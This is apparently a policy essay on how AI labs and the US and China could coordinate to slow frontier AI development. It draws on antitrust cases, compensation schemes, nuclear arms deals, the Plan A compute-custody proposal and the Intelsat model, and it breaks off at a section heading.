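In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce smog. The companies had agreed to share their patents on such devices without charge and, according to the government, to install the devices only on dates acceptable to all. A company that invented a better device could gain no advantage from it, so none had much reason to hurry.

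Outsiders had already exposed the delay. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers then fitted their own to those models. They settled the case in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned the arrangement and made them license the patents without charge.

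The second case ended in July 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014 they and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. All three could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but the agreement assured each of them that the others wouldn't try. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

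Competitors can evidently slow a technology together for years. But these companies were fairly equal, and the technology was an expense that few buyers would pay extra for. AI labs would be giving up a chance to overtake each other in something they badly want to sell, which none of these companies had to do.

### What antitrust law allows AI labs to do

US antitrust law limits what labs can agree on without government involvement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI privately agreed not to train models above a certain size, they would be limiting competition over their main product.

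Good intentions might not protect labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, on the ground that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab could argue that an AI slowdown is different because the product itself may be catastrophic, but relying on that argument would be risky.

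Paying a follower to slow down could be even riskier. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a drug company that paid makers of generic versions to stay out of the market for several years, and held that such deals can break antitrust law. A deal in which a leading lab paid a trailing one to stop training would look similar.

Labs can do several things more safely:

- One lab can slow down by itself, as Anthropic has, because the law covers agreements and not a company's own decisions.
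- Labs can jointly ask the government for binding rules. American courts protect lobbying even when the rules would reduce competition.
- They can usually share safety research and set common testing standards, if they don't also exchange release dates or training plans. The European Commission told the German carmakers that it had no objection to some of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

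Monitoring is more awkward because labs that want to check one another's restraint need to know what the others are training, and regulators treat exchanges of commercial secrets between rivals as a warning sign of collusion. Of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied, 79% exchanged sales figures. An outside evaluator who reported only whether a lab had kept to the rules would reduce this problem.

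A private agreement would also be fragile. American and European authorities reward the first cartel member to confess, as Daimler did, so any lab that came to regret the deal could safely end it by confessing. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when the authorities stepped up enforcement against international cartels.

For these reasons, a slowdown among American labs probably needs a law, or at least formal approval from the government. That would remove the legal risk and could bind a lab that didn't want to join.

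### Where the comparison fails

A cartel exists to raise its members' profits, and it can divide those profits as it likes, for example by giving a small member a double quota. An AI slowdown may well lower profits, and its main benefit is a smaller chance of catastrophe, which everyone shares. Negotiators can't give a reluctant follower a larger share of that benefit, so they have to offer it something else.

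A cartel can punish a cheat with a price war, which costs money but can end once it has served its purpose. If labs punished a cheat by racing again, they would bring back the danger that made them slow down, so the cheat might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

Outsiders benefit in both cases. A producer outside an oil cartel can sell as much as it likes at the price the cartel maintains, and a lab outside a slowdown gets a safer world and time to catch up. The follower in the earlier example has a 30% chance of winning a race and a 10% chance under a slowdown. If a full race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 40.6 to the follower and the slowdown 43.7, so it would join if a race were the only alternative. But if the others would slow down without it, and its absence raised the risk only from 5% to 10%, staying out would be worth at least 52.2.

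A cartel can survive the loss of some members. OPEC+ produced about 46% of the world's crude oil in 2025, and without the UAE its share would have been about 42%, which is still enough to affect prices. But an AI slowdown could lose most of its value if a single lab near the frontier stayed out, because that lab might be able to build a dangerous system on its own.

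## Compensating those who stay behind

Compensation is money, trade concessions or other benefits that a party gets for accepting a slowdown that leaves it behind. It makes the follower better off without changing its rank, unlike sharing the leader's models or computing power, which moves the follower up.

In the earlier example, where first place is worth 100, any payment between 5.6 and 19.6 leaves both sides better off than racing. If first place were worth $10 trillion to a government, the follower would need at least $560 billion, far more than the $30 billion tariff-reduction framework that came out of this year's meetings between Trump and Xi (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

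### What the leader could offer

| Payment | Who bears the cost | When the follower benefits | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The leading lab or its government | At once or in instalments | Narrows it if the follower can buy chips or hire researchers |
| Relief from chip export controls | The leading country, which gives up part of its advantage | When the chips arrive | Narrows it |
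| Market access | Companies that face new competition | When tariffs fall | Very little |
| Security guarantees | The leading government | Mostly in a later crisis | None directly |
| A share of later profits | The winner's shareholders | Only if AI pays off | Little until the money arrives |

A trailing American lab could spend cash on chips almost immediately, so paying it to slow down might finance its next attempt to catch up. China would find it harder to buy chips while export controls last, though it could put the money into Huawei's factories. Chips sent during a freeze would add to China's overhang. If four times the compute makes research twice as fast, as Gan assumes, doubling China's compute would make its research about 40% faster once the freeze ended.

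A leader would probably sacrifice least by offering tariff cuts, because trade usually benefits both sides. They are easy to reverse, which helps the leader punish cheating but gives the follower little security. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

A security guarantee makes second place less frightening. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. This would cost almost nothing. In the example with a 15% race risk, the follower would need no payment if reassurance raised the value of second place from 40 to about 62. But China would have to believe that the promise would still hold when the United States was at its strongest.

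### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that leading countries could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Only the last is compensation in the sense used here. Companies could give away part of their profits, governments could tax those profits and spend more on foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Cash has the advantage that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most.

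Some people support benefit sharing to speed up growth in poorer countries, and others to make those countries less dependent on foreign technology. Dennis and colleagues add that benefit sharing could make states less likely to race, because losing would hurt them less. A state might do better by cutting its own AI spending and taking a share of the proceeds than by competing in a race it would probably lose.

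A state that stays behind would have to trust the promise of compensation, and the record of foreign aid gives it little reason to. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income.

Most of the money in these proposals would also go to countries that are not close to the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats benefit sharing as a way to attract such states to a treaty. This might stop new competitors from joining the race, but it does nothing for China. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing with a rival in a scenario where the United States is extremely dominant and wants to reassure the others. By then, the rival would have little bargaining power.

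#### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they became enormous. In their illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing until its annual profits reach 0.1% of world output. It then owes 1% of any profits between that level and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

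Companies may find it easy to promise compensation early, because they don't expect to pay soon. But the delay is a problem for a follower, which would have to give up its chance of winning first, in return for money that arrives only if the leader succeeds and keeps its word.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. It capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

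#### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting rivals buy part of the leader. In his main example, one publicly traded American company develops AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Foreign governments and their citizens can buy shares in the company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and receive both profits and votes. Only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with extra votes, which would give governments a reason to sign.

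Foreign investors would need protection against the US government seizing the company. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties against nationalisation, and placing data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He thinks shareholding might make rivals somewhat less willing to race. In a preamble to the paper, he says he is not very confident in the model but wants people to be able to compare it with others.

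Suppose, in the example, that all the value of first place went to shareholders. If the follower would lose its shares in the leader by racing, a stake of about 6.5% would be enough to make it accept the slowdown. If it could race and keep the shares, it would need about 21.5%, because it would also profit from a race that the leader won. Strong property rights make the shares trustworthy, but they also let the follower keep them while racing, which weakens its reason to slow down.

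Profits are also only part of what governments want from AI. If profits made up half the value of first place, the follower would need a stake twice as large. And China might doubt that its stake was safe, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

### Export controls as a bargaining chip

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term "strategy of leverage" for trading American AI exports for political and technological concessions. In practice, Washington has relaxed its chip controls partly for money. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December he allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers for a 25% payment. The think tank FDD (2025) describes the H200 as nearly six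 times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Officials have reviewed licence applications case by case since January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Permission to sell has not reliably led to sales. FDD cited reports that China would limit purchases of some approved chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not selling in September. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government allowed it (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

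Washington has also been tightening the rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as would data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Beijing protested. Trump and Xi met three days later but left the chip dispute unresolved.

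#### The case for offering relief

Relief from chip controls is attractive as compensation because China has often asked for it. According to McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Americans sent technical experts to the only US-China talks on AI safety under President Biden, in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Relief needs no money from Congress, and the government can grant it one licence at a time.

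Relief from export controls may become less valuable to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are weakening the controls. If so, the United States should trade them away soon. But Huawei's chips still supply far less computing power than Nvidia's, so relief would probably remain valuable to China for some years.

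#### The case against

The obvious objection is that China needs chips more than anything else to catch up. The chips would also keep working if the agreement collapsed, and the United States could not take them back. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned more generally that bargaining country by country could lead to "lopsided deals that give away valuable technology".

McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, would tighten the controls first and negotiate later. He thinks this could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, and that China would then want talks even if they led to only modest limits on American AI. He also thinks China would be more likely to keep an agreement because it would fear being caught. This fits the acceptance condition, since a follower that is falling further behind may join without payment.

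But a United States two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits on itself, as Stafford and Trager's model suggests. Tightening could also provoke the reaction it is meant to prevent. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

China may also see relief as the return of something the United States had no right to take. Dennis and colleagues describe a form of coercion in which a leading state imposes new trade controls, then offers to ease them in return for an agreement that preserves its advantage. China has other ways to obtain relief. Rhodium Group interprets the earlier decision to allow H20 sales as partly an acknowledgement of China's leverage over critical raw materials. If China can get chips by threatening to withhold rare earths, it has little reason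 to slow its AI research in exchange for them.

### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and it could not readily have used the warheads because Russia kept control of the launch codes, but having them gave Ukraine something to bargain with.

In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a deal in Moscow. Ukraine would send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Russia would supply 100 tons of fuel and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million for the fuel and promised Ukraine aid, which it raised to $700 million that March.

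Ukraine also wanted security guarantees. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They called these promises "assurances" because the United States did not want to commit to defending Ukraine. The signatories had to consult one another if any of them broke a promise, and they had to go to the UN Security Council if an attack involved nuclear weapons.

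Ukraine shipped the last warheads in 1996 and received the fuel in exchange. But Russia broke its security promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

Ukraine was promised fuel and security assurances in exchange for its warheads. The fuel and warheads moved in the same months, so either side could stop if the other did. The assurances, however, had to last indefinitely after Ukraine had given up the warheads. Ukraine had already seen the danger of going first, because it had sent its short-range nuclear weapons to Russia by May 1992 without agreeing on compensation and had to bargain for it afterwards.

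### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea is a closer parallel to an AI freeze, because it agreed at first only to stop a programme, not to dismantle it. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for extracting plutonium, and stopped building two larger reactors. International inspectors watched the site.

In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. It also promised to move towards normal relations and to give a formal assurance that it would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' total cost of about $4.6 billion.

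The oil arrived, but often late. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them opposed paying for the oil. The United States did not substantially ease its sanctions until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, when the project was already years behind schedule.

North Korea kept the Yongbyon plants shut for eight years, and the two larger reactors never ran. But it also secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

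Each side can blame the other for the collapse. On a favourable view, the payment bought eight years without new plutonium for a few billion dollars, much of it never spent. Critics can reply that it paused only the part of the programme that inspectors could see. A freeze on large training runs could likewise leave labs free to work on algorithms.

### Objections to paying a follower

#### Payments may stop

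The commitment problem is that a leader that is safely ahead has little reason to keep paying. Ukraine's experience supports this objection, but North Korea's supports it only partly. North Korea had frozen its plants without destroying them, so it could still threaten to restart them, and the United States kept sending oil. A lab that stops training similarly keeps its staff, chips and models, which makes the leader more likely to go on paying but also makes the freeze easier to abandon.

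#### No sum may be enough

If the winner could dominate everyone else, second place might be worth nothing. In the example with a 15% race risk, the follower would then need compensation of 16 instead of 5.6. The leader would gain 26 from the slowdown, so it could still offer enough. But a winner able to dominate the follower could also take the money back. A government that fears this needs limits on what the leader can do with its AI as well as compensation.

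#### Others may threaten to race

Paying one follower may encourage others to start a programme in order to be paid to stop. Critics of the Agreed Framework with North Korea made this complaint, and ADM used much the same tactic to get its lysine quota. If every follower needed a payment of 5.6, the leader's gain of 19.6 would cover only three. The cost of frontier AI limits how many can make a credible threat, and an agreement could restrict payment to developers that were near the frontier before talks began. But that restriction would give governments a reason to inflate their programmes whenever they expected talks.

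#### Voters may object

American politics is especially hostile to such payments now. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reports that Trump's cabinet is divided over how to respond to advanced American chips reaching China. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chip smuggling. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that the scandal has renewed the debate over whether the United States does enough to keep its chips from China.

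Governments can make payments more acceptable by presenting them as trade. Trump could describe the H200 decision as a source of revenue, but Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that charging a levy undermines the claim that the controls are necessary for security. A general trade deal would avoid that problem. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng quotes, thinks farm trade is much easier to agree on than AI or chips. Combining tariff cuts for China with farm sales for the United States would at least give American voters something in return.

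### Terms that might hold

Compensation is most likely to work while the gap is small, because the follower can still credibly threaten to resume the race. A freeze also suits the small instalments described earlier, since a lab or country can give up one month of progress at a time and receive one month's payment, whereas Ukraine had to hand over each warhead for good. The payments should be hard to take back and preferably of little use for AI. The fuel for Ukraine's power stations met both conditions, but chips meet only the first.

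Small instalments may not reassure a follower that expects its position to weaken. The leader could therefore put the whole sum in an account controlled by a third party, who would release some of it each month as long as inspectors found no violation. The remaining balance would have to exceed what the follower could gain by leaving the agreement, so it could shrink as the follower's chance of winning a race fell. China would be unlikely to accept an account that Western governments could freeze, so the money would have to be held somewhere neither side controlled.

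Other countries could help the leader pay the follower. South Korea and Japan took on most of the cost of North Korea's reactors because they were within reach of its weapons. Every country is at risk from an AI catastrophe, so Europe, Japan and the Gulf states would also benefit if the United States and China slowed down. Their contributions could make a deal possible when the leader would gain too little to cover the compensation the follower would accept.

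## Pooling computing power

Compensation pays a follower to stay in second place, whereas pooling computing power can change the ranking, because some of the leader's chips no longer benefit only the leader. Pooling can take three forms, which affect the ranking differently.

Under joint custody, each country still owns its chips but keeps them at sites that its rival can inspect and perhaps switch off. The leader stays ahead, but the follower can see whether the leader is keeping to a limit. Under joint ownership, the members hold shares in one enterprise and divide its profits and votes. The member with the most shares may still dominate, but second place is worth more than before. Under joint use, one project trains models for everyone. The members then have equally good models, but some may be better able than others to seize the machines.

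### Joint custody under Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains it in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It has four main steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could check that they go to licensed buyers.
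2. Both countries declare their existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other can audit.
3. Existing companies keep training models there, under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. The companies publish their research, so several of them in several countries reach about the same level.
4. Each side gets the means to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal begins.

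The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also put chips in monitored sites, but it is meant to halt AI development, whereas Plan A would let development continue more slowly.

Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A government has to know where its chips are before it can put them in custody, and smuggling makes that harder. If China couldn't account for smuggled chips, the United States might suspect a secret project even if there were none. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

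#### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A addresses overhang with the power to destroy new data centres. If the deal collapsed, using that power would return both countries to roughly the compute they had at the start.

Kokotajlo suggests using two methods together. New American chips could need regular codes from China to keep working, and Chinese chips could likewise need codes from the United States. The countries could also build data centres within easy reach of each other, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could seize the other's data centres without bombing the other's home territory, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first.

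Each country would keep a reserve of compute that its rival couldn't destroy, in the same proportions as before the deal. Forethought points out that if both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. That would undo most of China's gains in compute, though China would still have the newer algorithms and probably the newer chip designs.

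If the United States broke the deal, China could punish it only by giving up most of its own progress, since the Americans would surely retaliate. Forethought argues that fear of retaliation, which stops countries from attacking each other in nuclear deterrence, would here stop a country from punishing a cheat. The punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots to prevent it from rebuilding quickly, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

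Kokotajlo replies that the cost is deliberate. He wants countries to be willing to accept it when they fear that a rival is about to overpower them, but not over a tariff. He concedes that a future American president might restart the race, and that other countries might let it happen because it would probably turn out fine. Even then, he says, the world would have had several more years to prepare. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to no deal, but it doesn't show that Plan A is better than an agreement that stops compute growth.

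He calls such an agreement "a very reasonable alternative". His main objections are that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that labs may need spare compute for safety. If the only safe way to build a model takes ten times as much computing, a lab with plenty of chips can still build it that way.

A country might also use its power to destroy data centres for unrelated reasons. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on chips than America's. China could then gain by destroying both sides' data centres, and American officials would foresee this. Early warning is another problem. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but experts may disagree about whether a rival has begun a dangerous AI project.

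#### Who decides what is allowed

Plan A says a lot about how governments would watch one another but little about how they would settle a disagreement. In a scene set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

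The forum post objects that an agreement should replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization tried to do for trade disputes. Its author asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" and doubts that the lack of a procedure is an oversight, because any tiebreaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The author also argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if countries had to muddle through each dispute. This may be true, but a government would be giving up the security of much of its economy, and it would want to know beforehand how a dispute could be decided against it.

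The role of other countries is equally unsettled. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of Plan A, they would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and would get data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo expects most major countries to join a body called the Consortium within a year or two, but says the team "sort of handwave" over how much power each would have.

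Some host countries would have leverage, because a country that hosted a rival's data centres could seize them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if Canada were chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz doesn't think persuading them would be especially hard if the money were good enough. Kokotajlo says that if Canada refused, another country would probably agree in return for money or influence over AI.

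#### Whether the leader would join

The most serious criticism, which Friedman makes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A would attract China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make the United States refuse. A deal that kept the United States far ahead would look like containment to China. Better monitoring can't help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

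The acceptance condition suggests that Friedman is right about the conflict but too pessimistic about resolving it. In the earlier example, the leader should accept a deal that makes the two sides exactly equal if it thinks the risk from racing is above about 19%. At 10%, the leader would lose 7.3 by accepting, but the follower would gain 14.3, so the follower could compensate the leader for letting it catch up. They could also agree on something short of equality, as Plan A does for compute.

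Kokotajlo thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not under present conditions, so to him the deal is obviously in America's interest. An American official who put the risk at 5% would think the plan gave away America's lead for nothing. Much of the argument about whether Plan A is politically realistic is about how likely loss of control is.

Kokotajlo also offers reasons that don't depend on losing control of AI. Whoever commanded a superintelligence might become a dictator, so Americans should worry about a struggle between their president and the head of an AI company. Rivals that expected to lose everything might start a war. These reasons apply to most Americans, but less to the few people who might win such a struggle, and those few would be among the negotiators.

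He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. But he doesn't think China wants one now either, since its leaders probably believe their position will improve with time. He expects them to change their minds if they conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep them behind. The forum post says this is unlikely, because China already leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Plan A's reply was that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. In the arms-control cases, too, the side that was losing ground tended to accept limits. This means the two countries may never want a deal at the same time.

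China's leaders might refuse a deal even if it would benefit their country. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that Plan A could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while leaving Xi and his circle with less power over them. Another replied that losing a race to superintelligence would endanger those leaders more. Friedman thinks they may understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

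The project's own forecasts are modest. In an interview, Kokotajlo gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, while Friedman cites individual authors' estimates of 3% to 15%. According to Friedman, the project also estimates about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections that either side could reverse. Kokotajlo has moved partway toward this approach and now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it.

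### One laboratory for everyone

Joint use would go further than Plan A, since national companies would no longer train competing models. Supporters of joint use often call for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. CERN does no military work and publishes its results.

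CERN has no power to stop others from doing particle physics, and the United States and the Soviet Union both built their own large accelerators. A joint AI laboratory without the power to stop others would add a competitor to the race. It would slow AI development only if its members also stopped training frontier models elsewhere.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis included such a ban in their 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have been the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium would have been highly secure, and the countries that signed would have shared the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

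A laboratory like this would largely remove the rank-order effect among its members. A follower would give up its chance of finishing first, but it would get the same models as the leader. The leader would have to hand its best models and researchers to a project it did not control. The location of the machines would matter because the host country could keep them if the project failed. Researchers would go home with what they had learned.

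#### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered an arrangement like this for nuclear energy in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear activities, and no country would be able to use its UN veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

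The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. The Americans had about nine at the time, and the Soviet Union had none. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans were still armed. Even after the last American bomb was gone, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build one.

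Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. The Americans would have given up their advantage before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

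Rank only partly explains the Soviet refusal. Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors, and he had good reason to expect that America's friends would outvote him on the new authority. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so the Soviet Union was a follower that expected to catch up. It might well have refused a fairer version of the plan too.

Any attempt to pool AI would revive the dispute over who should disarm first. If the United States kept its best models and chips until a joint laboratory was running, China would be in the Soviet position. If the United States handed them over at the start, it would have to trust untested inspections. The two sides could exchange control in small steps, but models are harder to hand over than bombs because the owner can keep a copy.

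The American report on which Baruch based his plan had a useful idea about withdrawal. It suggested spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries. A country that seized those on its soil would gain little, because others could do the same. Plan A's data centres in foreign countries serve a similar purpose.

### Shares in a joint enterprise

A more encouraging precedent for joint ownership is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model because satellites, like AI, were profitable and strategically important.

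In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and the money to build the satellite system alone. It involved other countries mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, and it needed foreign cooperation to build ground stations. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The members put in capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology.

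Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system, which favoured the country with the most international telephone calls:

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, whatever its use |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
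| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

New members diluted the founders' votes but together could never hold more than 17%. The Americans could block anything, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision they also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In practice most votes were unanimous.

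The Americans got favourable terms quickly because they promised to renegotiate them, and they did so even though they expected to lose their majority. This is a rare case of a leader giving up control on a schedule it had agreed to in advance.

But the followers in Intelsat were allies with little chance of winning alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched its own system, which remained small. Armed forces also kept separate satellites, so the most sensitive uses never entered the pool. An AI project could not easily exclude such uses, because the same model might serve a hospital and an army.

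#### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as work in progress, turns the model into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The shares would be as follows:

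| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners.

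Several rules would limit what the United States could take if it left. Half of the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

Forethought says the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". That is the main reason for the United States to join, though it would also gain shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The other countries could also pressure it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought admits that such threats seem unlikely today but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was near.

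This is a good bargain for America's allies, since most of them have little chance of leading alone, but it comes close to locking China into a lower rank. China would not be a founder. If it stopped training frontier models, it would be entitled to roughly 1% of the equity, based on its population, along with limited access to the project's models and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

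In the earlier example, suppose one joint enterprise replaced the race and was worth as much as first and second place together, or 140. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 133. If the race carries a 15% risk, the leader needs at least 52% of the enterprise to do better than racing, and the follower needs at least 37%. Even if China bought all the equity on sale to newcomers, it would have about 24%, which is well below either share.

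How the parties divided shares would matter as much as it does in OPEC. Shares in proportion to chips would give a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute only 10%, and the parties might not agree on how many chips each has. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75% of global AI compute and China at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Shares by population would favour China and India, and the United States would not accept them. Intelsat's formula, based on use, would reward whichever country adopted AI fastest.

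The project might not slow AI down either. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as companies would manage alone, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause for a few months when the danger is greatest. The larger runs would speed up AI at first, and if China stayed out of the project, it would have a strong reason to speed up too.

### Pooling among followers

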